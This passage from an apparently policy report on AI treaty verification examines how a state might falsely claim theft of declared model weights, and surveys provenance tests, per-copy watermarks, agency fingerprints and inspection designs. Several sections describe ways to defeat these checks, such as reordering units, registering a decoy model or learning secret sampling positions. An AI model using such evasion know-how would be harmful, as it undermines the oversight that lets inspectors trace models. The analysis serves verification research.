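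Theft is therefore the best cover story only when the other cover stories are implausible. The adapted model must be too capable to pass for an open model, too expensive for the army to have built alone, and too clearly linked to the declared weights for the state to deny the connection.

### When the rules make a false claim worthwhile

A state has reason to make a false claim of theft only if the treaty forbids what its army did. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, a government whose army had adapted a model within the limit of 10²² operations could probably admit it. A false claim makes more sense under a treaty that restricts any undeclared military version of a declared model, however little computation went into it, because the state would then have a reason to hide even adaptations below the compute threshold.

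A false claim of theft is also more useful to the state if the agency records the theft, grants the state leniency and closes the case. Anyone who later finds an adapted copy will then already have an official explanation for it. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness, since an entry for "other loss" removes missing plutonium from the unexplained total.

Limits on inspections also help a dishonest state. If inspectors may visit only the company that reported the theft, they won't see the places where the army might keep a copy of the weights. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections by consensus. That rule appears to let either country block an inspection of itself, which would make a false claim of theft less risky.

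Treaty drafters could remove much of the benefit of a false theft claim by making a state responsible for any version of its declared weights that its armed forces held, no matter who first took the file. A theft claim could still explain copies found with foreign forces or unknown attackers, so the agency would have to investigate those. A state that recovered a stolen copy could avoid blame by reporting it at once.

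A second rule could keep every theft report open and treat it as evidence but not as proof. The agency would warn other states and help the victim without making a finding about where else the weights had gone.

### The case for ignoring the problem

One can reasonably object that false claims of theft are too unlikely to shape a treaty. Nobody has found a case of a state reporting a nuclear theft to hide its own diversion, even though nuclear accounting gives a state more reason to lie than it would have with model weights. A false claim about weights needs an unusual combination of circumstances, and most armies would find it easier to use an open model. Negotiators have limited time and might do better to spend it on inspections of large data centres.

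Armies also do much of this work openly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for military technology that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. The American and South Korean projects described their methods in public papers. If governments are willing to publicize military adaptation, they seem to have little reason to falsely claim a theft to hide it.

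That openness is weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty, because no agreement forbids the work today and a ban would give some of them a reason to hide it. The objection is still persuasive for an invented theft, which is expensive and easy to get wrong. It would be a mistake to make every victim of theft prove its innocence to catch a trick that may never be tried, especially since this would discourage honest states from reporting.

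The objection is much weaker when a state later uses a real theft as an excuse. This takes no planning and almost no effort, and the state may have many thefts to choose from, since most of the best-resourced state attacks known to RAND's experts never became public. The same uncertainty also hurts honest states, because a government that has truly lost its weights can't show that its army has no copy, and rivals can accuse it of diversion whenever an adapted version appears.

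## Can a suspect model be traced to declared weights, and to one copy of them?

Once investigators have linked an army's adapted model to the declared weights, its government's main remaining excuse is that the weights were stolen. A provenance test checks for that link by looking for statistical traces that survive further training. Hashes can't establish the link, because any further training changes them.

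In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one of these tests to compare the model that leaked from Mistral in January 2024 with Llama 2, which Meta had published. Independently trained models would look this similar less than once in 10³⁰⁷ cases, so the Mistral model was almost certainly built on Llama 2. The test could not have shown who leaked it.

Researchers usually define a fingerprint as a trait that a model acquires in ordinary training, whereas a watermark is a trait that someone adds on purpose (*AdaptPrint*, 2026).

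### Comparing the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them, but the finished weights still depend on their starting values. Investigators try to reject the null hypothesis that the suspect and declared models started from independent random numbers, and they need the full weights of both models to run this test.

The test of Zhu and colleagues relies on the fact that each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units in an arbitrary order. Unit 5 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model, but in a fine-tuned copy it usually will. The test has four steps:

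1. Take the weights that feed each unit in a layer of the first model, and measure their similarity to those of every unit in the same layer of the second.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether units in the same position were paired with each other.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all layers.

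The third step uses a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. In a lightly altered copy, r is close to 1. In unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, and r is close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 published models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The test did not wrongly flag two models that the researchers trained on the same data but from different random numbers.

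Reordering the units can defeat this version, so the researchers also built a more robust one. It compares two sets of weights that must be reordered together for the model to keep working. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values should be. It still detected a copy after the researchers replaced any one of 32 blocks of weights and retrained that block from scratch.

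Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables of numbers that represent each token. They find the rotation that best lines up one table with the other, then measure how closely it resembles a simple reordering of the columns. If the table has n columns and the resemblance score is c, then approximately

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

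The factor n! accounts for the method trying every possible order. In one experiment, researchers deleted a small model's token table, which had 896 columns, and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5. The formula gives a number far above 1 for that score, so there was no evidence of descent. After 3.3 billion tokens, the score was 179.6 and p was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The method made no errors on a public benchmark.

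Such tiny p-values account only for coincidence, not for a mislabelled file, a software bug or a wrong assumption about how someone trained the model, which are likelier mistakes in a real case. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives a more realistic figure. Its tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. If those pairs were independent, that result would still be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%.

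A match also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. If a company built its declared model on a free one, an army that adapted the same free model would also have a matching model. The agency would have to show that the suspect is closer to the declared weights than to their public ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein say they cannot yet answer questions like this with their method. Distillation creates the opposite problem, because the new model shares no weights with the original and so looks unrelated.

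### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had published. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work. HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had expanded the finished model into a larger one with many specialised parts and trained it further.

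The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), uses a much simpler method than the tests above. In every layer, four grids of weights control how the model relates tokens to each other. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each grid, which gave them four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that Alibaba itself had upcycled from a smaller Qwen also had curves similar to its parent's.

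zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a line in Pangu's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, a day after the paper appeared. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code. That would explain the copyright line, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights. The Decoder noted that the analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub.

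The method reduces each grid of millions of weights to one number, and models with similar designs could have similar curves for reasons unrelated to descent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing ways of comparing weights can fail to tell models apart in many cases. The comparison group of twelve models was also too small to establish a false-alarm rate much below 5%, since it makes only 66 pairs, several of them known relatives.

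The method still has some value. In Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, it was right 99.6% of the time and found 99.2% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even so, they list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". The correlation makes it reasonable to suspect derivation, and the copyright line adds little to that suspicion. Neither is enough for a finding that a treaty body could act on.

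Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the dispute was in the press, and that people argued for days about a score of 0.927 before anyone showed them what unrelated models score. An agency could avoid both problems by publishing its method and the scores of unrelated models before it had a suspect. But it would usually have less to work with, because an army would not release its model's weights, whereas Huawei had released Pangu's.

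### Comparing the answers

If investigators can only send questions to a suspect model, they can check whether it answers like the declared one. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random fragments of text and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its parents. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the declared model no more often than with a control.

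Suppose that over 3,000 prompts a suspect agrees with the declared model 45% of the time and with the closest control 41% of the time. The test statistic is

z = (0.45 − 0.41) ÷ √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 3.1

where 0.43 is the average of the two rates and 0.57 is the remainder. Chance alone would produce such a gap about once in a thousand tests. The declared model has to beat every control, and the researchers tighten the threshold to allow for the repeated comparisons. With ten controls the strictest threshold is 0.005, so this suspect would fail the test of innocence.

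Across more than 600 published models, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. For those figures, the test had to pick the parent from a list. An agency would usually name the declared model in advance, which makes the test easier, and almost every link reported in that version was correct. All the models had 4 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

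Using more prompts doesn't always make the test more reliable. With more prompts, it detected weaker similarities, some of them between models that were merely alike, and a larger share of the links it reported were wrong. Poorly chosen controls increased that share even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported links were correct on the more varied of two benchmarks.

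Similar answers are weak evidence for tracing a model, because they can arise without one model being derived from the other. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares models by their one-word answers and finds that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family are each other's closest match. The paper points out that this does not prove that one came from the other. Two developers who train on much the same text can end up with models that agree more than a model and its derivative do.

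Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test whether a suspect model reflects the order of the original model's training data. Models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data, the order is random, and an independent developer could not reproduce it by accident. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the original training run.

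The tester measures how probable the suspect finds each of many training passages and correlates this with the passages' places in the order. For a correlation r over n passages,

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a test over many passages can still detect it. With r = 0.01 and a million passages, t is about 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²³ tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. They also found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that one widely used research model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented.

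This test needs the developer's ordered training data, which companies guard closely. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order in which Wikipedia articles appeared in training. The test works best if the tester can see the probability the suspect model gives each token. When a service returns only text, the tester must estimate those probabilities from its answers, though the researchers still got low p-values that way.

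### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also mark a model before any weights go missing. The simplest way is to train the model to reply to one secret random string with another, then later send the first string to a suspect model. If the reply is eight random letters, a model that does not come from the marked weights (the null hypothesis) would produce it by chance about once in 26⁸, or 209 billion, attempts. Investigators only need to be able to send the suspect model a prompt, but they have to keep the string secret until then.

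A mark like this is the same in every copy, so it identifies only the model. If each copy has a different mark, a leaked file can be traced to the copy it came from. Mistral's chief executive described the model that leaked in 2024 as watermarked, so at least one company has marked weights before giving them to customers.

The following design for per-copy marks is a worked example borrowed from image watermarking, and nobody has tested it on a frontier model. For each registered copy, the agency draws a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each of m chosen weights. It then nudges each of those weights up or down by a tiny amount δ according to its sign. When a suspect file turns up, investigators calculate a score for every registered copy:

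z = Σ (w′ − w) × s ÷ (σ × √m)

Here w′ is a weight in the suspect file, w is the same weight before marking, s is the sign (+1 or −1) and σ is the typical size of the changes that later training made. If the suspect does not come from that copy (the null hypothesis), z should be within two or three of zero. If it does, z should be about δ × √m ÷ σ.

Suppose that δ is a hundredth of σ and the agency marks a million weights. The true source then scores about 10. If the company has 11 registered copies and the agency sets the threshold at 5, the chance that any of the 10 wrong copies scores above it is about one in 300,000. Investigators need the suspect model's weights for this test, and they first have to undo any reordering.

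Per-copy marks would be most useful against a state that uses a real theft as an excuse. If thieves took copy 4 in March, but an adapted model found on an army's network has the mark of copy 9, the March theft doesn't explain that model. But if the army had also taken its weights from copy 4, the mark would be consistent with the government's claim that the model came from the theft.

The state must not know the patterns, because it could then order the company to put the stolen copy's mark into the army's file. The agency's own equipment would therefore have to add the marks when it registers each copy. It would also have to mark the company's master file and any versions saved late in training, because an army that took an unmarked file would leave nothing to trace. Even then, a mark identifies only the file, so if forty engineers can read copy 9, the mark does not show which of them copied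 it.

### What survives alteration

An army will have changed the model, and may have tried to hide where it came from. The methods differ in how well they cope:

| Method | Further training | Compression | Merging with other models | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Survives hundreds of billions of tokens | Usually survives | Survives if investigators have the likely parents | Simple tests fail, and stronger ones resist some known changes |
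| Comparing answers | Finds most derived models | Probably survives, because the answers change little | Uncertain | Largely untested |
| Training order | Usually survives | Probably survives | Has survived the averaging of related models | Largely untested |
| Planted marks | Some survive, but training often destroys marks in a model's text | Depends on the mark | Weaker | Vulnerable if someone finds the mark |

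Compression leaves the pattern of the weights mostly intact. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 7-billion-weight model with a version rounded to about four bits per weight and measured a similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Their tool can't fully read some compressed formats, and at this level of rounding it cannot distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

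The tool can also estimate how much of each model went into a merged one. One developer had published the proportions for a merge of three models as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If an army merged a declared model with a free one, investigators might therefore be able to estimate how much of each it had used. But they would first have to guess which models were merged, and the estimates are misleading if they leave one out.

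In the per-copy design, rounding adds noise. If the noise made σ ten times larger, the true source would score 1 instead of 10, and the agency would have to mark 100 million weights to bring the score back to 10. Averaging two marked copies would halve the strength of both marks, so each would score about 5.

Deliberate removal is the hardest problem for all these methods. Some crude attempts fail. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 54% to 26%, about the same as guessing, while the resemblance that their method measures stayed above 99% of its maximum. Cleverer changes can defeat the simpler tests while leaving a model's answers intact. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

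Nikolić and colleagues tested only models whose makers had not tried to disguise them. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test based on a suspect model's text answers, assumes that the model's maker may know the general method but not the particular questions. An intelligence service with a year to prepare is a tougher opponent than either study considered. The published error rates are best read as applying to a state that doesn't try to disguise its model.

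The compute threshold limits one way of hiding a model's origin. Heavy retraining can wear away the similarities to the original weights, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that changes this extreme approach the cost of training a new model. An adaptation small enough to stay below the threshold is therefore likely to leave plenty of evidence in the weights, unless the army also disguises them. The threshold doesn't help against disguises that need little computation.

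### Fingerprints held by an agency

An agency can store fingerprints of declared models instead of full copies. A store of full copies would be a prime target for thieves. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint for a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 1.5 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the 15-gigabyte original. It consists of small samples of weights from fixed positions and summary statistics for the layers, which aren't enough to run the model. Their reference files for 37 models fit into 57 megabytes.

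A treaty agency could use the same approach. This is again a worked design:

1. When a state declares a model, inspectors calculate the fingerprint at the company's site, on the agency's own equipment, from the file whose hash is in the copy register.
2. They take away the fingerprint and leave the weights.
3. They send test questions to the service the company runs, to check that the registered file is the model it really uses.
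4. If a suspect file turns up, the agency samples it at the same positions and compares the two.

The third step matters because a state planning a secret adaptation could register a decoy. Checks against the decoy's fingerprint would then always clear the state's army.

Bin Adil and Aamir publish their sampling positions so that anyone can repeat a result. An agency would do better to choose its own and keep them secret until a dispute, since a state that knew them could alter only those parts. During a dispute, the agency could let both sides' experts rerun the comparison. For tests that query the model, it could store unused questions with the declared model's answers. For the training-order test, it could store sample passages with their positions in the training order.

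*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), which deals mainly with image generators, recommends keeping a fingerprint for each base model and treating a suspect whose fingerprint is far from every one of these as a new branch. The method usually traced lightly altered image generators to their base but rarely traced heavily altered ones, which is a reason not to rely on a suspect's answers alone.

### Models that nobody may test

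All of this requires investigators to have the weights or a way to query the model. If an army runs its model on a classified network, inspectors have neither. The state can refuse access because the model's answers could reveal its training data, targets or weaknesses, a reason other governments would also give.

Inspectors might have some of the model's text, for example from intercepted reports. Kuditipudi and colleagues have two tests for this. One looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens even when nobody has altered the model. The other can work with a few hundred, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order. Repeating the last 2% for the invented model in the opening section would take

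0.02 × 4.5 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²³ operations

for each repetition, just under the level at which the draft treaty discussed earlier would ban a training run. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model and 640 tokens of text, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but in a quarter of cases it was 0.06 or higher. That is too weak to support an accusation.

A foreign intelligence service might have stolen the file itself. Letting the agency test it might expose a spy, and the CIA's unreleased results from Dimona suggest that the service might keep the file secret. The accused state could also fairly object that even a real match would not prove the accusation, because a rival that had itself stolen the declared weights could train them on military texts and say it had found the result on the army's network.

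The state could offer a compromise in which sealed equipment compares the military model with the reference fingerprint and reveals only whether they match. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a cryptographic framework for checking its fingerprint without direct access to the weights. That fingerprint is based on how a model refuses requests, which is risky for military models because armies often want fewer refusals. With any fingerprint, the state still chooses which file the equipment tests, so it could submit a harmless model and keep using the suspect one.

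### What a match leaves open

A match between a suspect model and the declared weights refutes a government's claim that its army built the model independently. If the declared weights have no public ancestor that could explain the similarity, the match also refutes the claim that the army started from a public model. It doesn't refute a claim that the weights were stolen, because a thief's copy and a copy ordered by a ministry contain the same numbers, and any model trained from either copy will have the same ancestry.

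The effect on the odds makes this plain:

odds of a staged theft after the test = odds before × P(match if staged) ÷ P(match if real)

If the suspect model came from the declared weights whether the theft was real or staged, a good test has a probability close to 1 of finding a match in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then also close to 1, so investigators who put the chance of a staged theft at 30% before the test should still put it at about 30% after a match.

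## How could inspectors tell a real theft from a staged one?

Much of the evidence inspectors find first will fit a real theft and a staged one equally well, just as a provenance match does. In both cases, the declared file is still in place, the copy register balances and the government denies wrongdoing. Poor security at the company doesn't help inspectors tell the two apart either, because a government staging a theft would pick a company that thieves could plausibly have robbed.

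Inspectors can look for evidence that would be more likely if the theft was staged than if it was real, or the reverse. The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theft was staged divided by its probability if the theft was real.

A ratio of 3 triples the odds of a staged theft, and a ratio of 1/3 cuts them to a third.

| Evidence | If the theft was real | If the government staged it |
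|---|---|---|
| Traces of a break-in | Usually some, partly in records held abroad | None, or only in records the government controls |
| Outgoing data | Enough to carry the file, unless someone carried out a drive | Possibly too little |
| Copy the adapted model came from | One that the thieves could reach | Possibly another copy |
| Version of the declared model | No newer than the theft | Possibly newer |
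| Military training data | Nothing that only the army held | Possibly the army's own manuals or recordings |
| Date of the report | Soon after the company noticed | Often after someone found the adapted model |
| The army's chips, spending and staff | No sign of the work | Some use that nobody can explain |
| Witnesses | Know of a break-in | Some know of an order to hand over the weights |

Evidence about the break-in can't settle every case. A government could use a real theft to explain why its army has a copy of the model, when the army in fact took that copy separately. The traces of the break-in would be genuine, so only evidence about the army and its model could show where the army's copy came from.

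### Testing a claim of staging in Syria

Chemical weapons inspectors have had to test a claim that an attack was staged. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, chlorine gas killed 43 people in a building in Douma, near Damascus. Syria and Russia said armed groups and rescue workers had staged the incident to blame the Syrian army. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the international ban on such weapons, assigned a team to identify who was responsible.

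The OPCW team investigating the 2018 chemical attack in Douma drew up four scenarios, including the one Syria and Russia had put forward (OPCW, 2023). For each, it considered both that commanders might have given the order and that a rogue unit might have acted alone. It then looked for physical consequences that would differ between the scenarios. Specialists simulated almost 80,000 paths the two gas cylinders could have taken, and two outside institutions dropped cylinders to see how they behaved. Atlas News' *OPCW Investigation Blames Syrian Military for 2018 Chemical Attack in Douma* (2023) quotes the finding that staging "is not supported by the chemical data". The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

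An AI agency could copy much of this. It should test the accused government's explanation as seriously as the others, and consider that a military laboratory may have taken the weights without telling ministers. But the OPCW team had physical samples, and the way chlorine compounds spread through a building is hard to forge, whereas whoever keeps a computer log can rewrite it.

Syria also withheld evidence. It told the OPCW in May 2018 that it had stored the two cylinders securely for its own investigation, and in July 2021 that they had been destroyed. It never shared the results of that investigation. The team had samples to analyse only because other OPCW staff had collected them within three weeks of the attack.

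An AI agency would need to secure its evidence even earlier. In one worked-out design, each company would send the agency a hash of its access and network logs every day. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if the government later hands over a log for March that doesn't match the hash filed in March, someone has changed the log. A government could still have false entries written on the day, but it would have to know in March what story they needed to support.

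### Traces of the break-in

A thief who copies weights over a network usually leaves several traces, such as a login at an odd hour, software the intruder installed, a complete read of the file and a large outgoing transfer. Investigators can check whether these are consistent with one another. Suppose a government says that thieves sent a one-terabyte model abroad over a weekend, but the site sent out only 40 gigabytes more than its known uses required during that time. Even compressed to half its size, the model would have been too large to send in that amount of data, so either the thieves took it some other way or there was no theft.

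The government may control the company's logs, but it doesn't control the records of foreign internet carriers and hosting companies. If a rented server abroad received a terabyte on the night of the reported theft, the hosting company probably has a billing record. A government could fake the transfer by renting the server itself and sending it random data, because encrypted traffic looks much the same whatever it contains. Inspectors would then want to know who paid for the server and whether the same intruders had stolen from anyone else. A theft is more believable if the attacker is known from several other break-ins, although an intelligence service can imitate a known group's tools.

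Finding no traces of a theft is only weak evidence that it was staged. Skilled state intruders often go unnoticed for years, and an insider can copy the weights to a memory card without using the network. A government staging a theft can therefore claim one that would have left no traces.

### What the adapted model contains

The army's adapted model can contain better evidence than the logs, because a government can't easily edit a file that someone else already has. Suppose the claimed theft took place in March and the company kept training its model until June. If a provenance test shows that the army's model descends from the June version, the March thieves could not have supplied it. The government would then have to claim a second theft, produce traces of it, and explain why it wasn't reported. It could avoid this problem by giving the army only the version that the thieves supposedly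 took.

A mark unique to each copy can contradict the alibi in the same way, unless the army used the copy named in the theft report. A planner who took both precautions would leave inspectors little to find in the declared part of the model.

The military part is harder to clean. Suppose inspectors have 200 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about details in an unpublished radar manual. The null hypothesis is that the model never trained on the manual, in which case it should get about 50 right by guessing, with a standard deviation of

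√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6

A score of 90 would be more than six standard deviations above that. General knowledge of radar could raise the score, so inspectors should also ask unrelated models the same questions.

A high score would show that whoever adapted the model had the manual. That points to the army, but thieves who had broken into the defence ministry could have had it too. The inspectors also need a copy of the manual. The accused army won't offer one, and a rival intelligence service that supplies a stolen copy could also have trained the model on it to frame the army. An army can also keep such secrets out of the weights by letting the model look up documents when it answers.

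Testing a model's knowledge of recent events doesn't help inspectors tell a real theft from a staged one. If a model reported stolen in March can describe a battle fought in August, someone trained it after the battle, but thieves could have done that as easily as the army.

### The date of the report

A late report might double the odds that a theft was staged, but it shouldn't raise them much further. A government that reports a theft only after a foreign intelligence service has found its army's model looks as if it needed an excuse, but honest victims are often late too. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, took weeks or months to recognise the incidents they disclosed in July 2026. An early report is some evidence of honesty, unless the government filed it early to look honest.

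Inspectors may learn more from what the company did before it reported the theft than from the date of the report. A company that believes it has been robbed will replace its passwords and keys, suspend accounts and call in outside investigators, often within hours and at some expense. If its security staff did none of this until the ministry called, the theft looks staged. This test fails if the government's own intelligence service secretly broke in, because the company would then react as any victim would.

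Investigators can look at what the government did after it reported the theft. A robbed government normally wants the thieves caught, so it opens a criminal case and asks foreign police for records from the servers the thieves used. A government that staged the theft has reason not to ask. It can say that it fears exposing its sources, but a government that was really robbed sometimes has the same fear.

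### Chips, money and staff

An army that adapted a model must have used computers to do it. Two surveys of how states could verify agreements on AI cover this kind of evidence, though neither sets out to explain how a particular copy reached an army. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips, which would log what the chips do
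- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle detect a violation without the others. But the survey is about computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, and a military adaptation can be far smaller. Sixteen chips running for 18 days use

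16 × 18 × 24 ≈ 6,900 chip-hours

A data centre that runs 2,000 chips for 90 days uses 4.3 million chip-hours, so the adaptation would be 0.16% of the total. According to the survey, small uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error, though chip features and network devices might still catch them. But engineers have yet to solve several technical problems, and an army would have to accept the equipment on its own machines.

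The other survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), covers how to locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and make sure that tests examine the right model. Its most useful idea for a theft case is to confine a model's weights to a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop the host government's own insiders. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. If it worked, finding that an army had a copy would mean that someone had defeated the monitoring, and investigators would have only a few places to look.

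Until then, paper records may be more useful than sensors. An army needs people to prepare its data and test the result, and it may rent chips or borrow engineers from the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot rented chips and unusual hiring. If three of the company's engineers joined a defence contractor the month after the supposed theft, inspectors would have reason to interview them. But the government can hide such moves under another project's name, or give the work to soldiers already on the payroll.

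### People who would know

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could set up both within a year. There are precedents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit.

Inspectors would learn most from people who handled the company's response, such as the engineer who first noticed something and the person who maintains the access logs. Inspectors should interview these people separately and compare their answers with records that the government can't change. A government can coach its witnesses, particularly if it knows what inspectors will ask. In 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker,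 *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025).

A government can also frighten witnesses. The OPCW team received reliable reports that doctors, nurses and rescuers who knew about Douma had faced threats, and it didn't approach witnesses if contact might endanger them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors secure. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who talked to the inspectors. Rewards may also help. The American securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about 600 million dollars in 2023. An agency that offered rewards would have to confirm each story before paying, since rewards also attract false stories.

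These methods depend on how many people know the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 287 people then has a 94% chance of coming out within a year, while one shared by 20 people has an 18% chance. Over five years the chance for the smaller group rises to 63%, so an agency should keep its channels open long after a case goes quiet. A government that picks loyal people and watches them closely will be more likely to keep its secret than these figures suggest.

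Foreign intelligence could provide the most decisive evidence, such as an intercepted order telling the company to hand over the weights. The international agency that Scher and colleagues propose would rely mainly on member states for intelligence, and the IAEA has often learned of violations that way. But the states that supply it have their own interests. Iran rejected part of the IAEA's case, saying it rested on "false and fabricated documents" from an enemy, and outsiders can't easily check such a complaint when the source is secret. An agency should use intelligence to decide where to look and, if it can, base its findings on what it then confirms itself.

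### How inspectors could enter a military site

At some point inspectors may need to see the army's computers. During a short-notice inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. States have practised these inspections, but nobody requested a real one in the convention's first 25 years. Applying these rules unchanged would defeat an AI inspection, because the state could log off the computers that hold the model.

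A workable version would let a machine look at the files while the inspectors look at the machine. The following steps are a worked design:

1. The agency names a site. Its staff watch the exits while the army covers weapons, papers and screens, and escorts stay with the inspectors from then on.
2. Inspectors count the servers and choose which ones to test.
3. Army technicians connect the storage of each chosen server to a sealed machine that both sides have examined. It compares every large file of weights with the agency's reference fingerprints.
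4. For each server the machine displays "match", "no match" or "unreadable". It never leaves the site, and the army may destroy its memory afterwards.

Letting inspectors choose the servers limits the army's ability to offer a harmless file for testing. If the army runs the model on 16 of a site's 400 servers, the sampling formula that inspectors use for containers of plutonium gives

400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)) ≈ 54

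servers for a 90% chance of including at least one of the 16. "Unreadable" would usually mean that the file is encrypted, and the army would have to unlock it for the machine or explain why not.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a stricter arrangement for examining secret data. Inspectors supply and guard the computers in an inner room. The host state guards the room around it, blocks radio signals and searches the operators as they leave, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment. According to the survey, even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, which is a good reason to allow the machine only three answers.

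Delay is a bigger problem for inspectors than secrecy. Under the tentative draft treaty, a state has 24 hours to admit inspectors, but an army can wipe a server in minutes. Suppose an army that staged a theft has an 80% chance of removing the model before inspectors arrive, and inspectors find nine in ten of the models that remain. Inspectors would then find nothing in 82% of inspections of guilty armies and in all inspections of innocent ones. If they put the chance of staging at 50% beforehand, finding nothing should lower it only to 45%.

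States can also weaken inspections by choosing who carries them out. The IAEA complained in May 2025 that Iran had removed experienced inspectors, and Iran answered that its agreement gave it the right to do so. An agreement on AI could let a state reject individual inspectors when it joins, but not once an investigation has begun.

Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors can monitor the data centres without entering military sites. This makes routine inspections easier for states to accept, but it doesn't address the case where an army keeps a small number of chips, such as sixteen, in a barracks.

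### Two clues and a skilled insider

With several clues, inspectors can multiply their likelihood ratios, provided that the clues are independent. The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, inspectors think one claim of theft in five is staged, so the odds are 1 to 4. They then learn two things:

- Part of the company's access log is missing. This happens in 60% of staged thefts and 20% of real ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.
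- No carrier or hosting company outside the government's control has a record of the data leaving. This happens in 75% of staged thefts and 15% of real ones, which gives a ratio of 5.

If the clues are independent, the odds become

1/4 × 3 × 5 = 15/4

or a probability of 15/19, about 79%. That sounds like enough to accuse a government.

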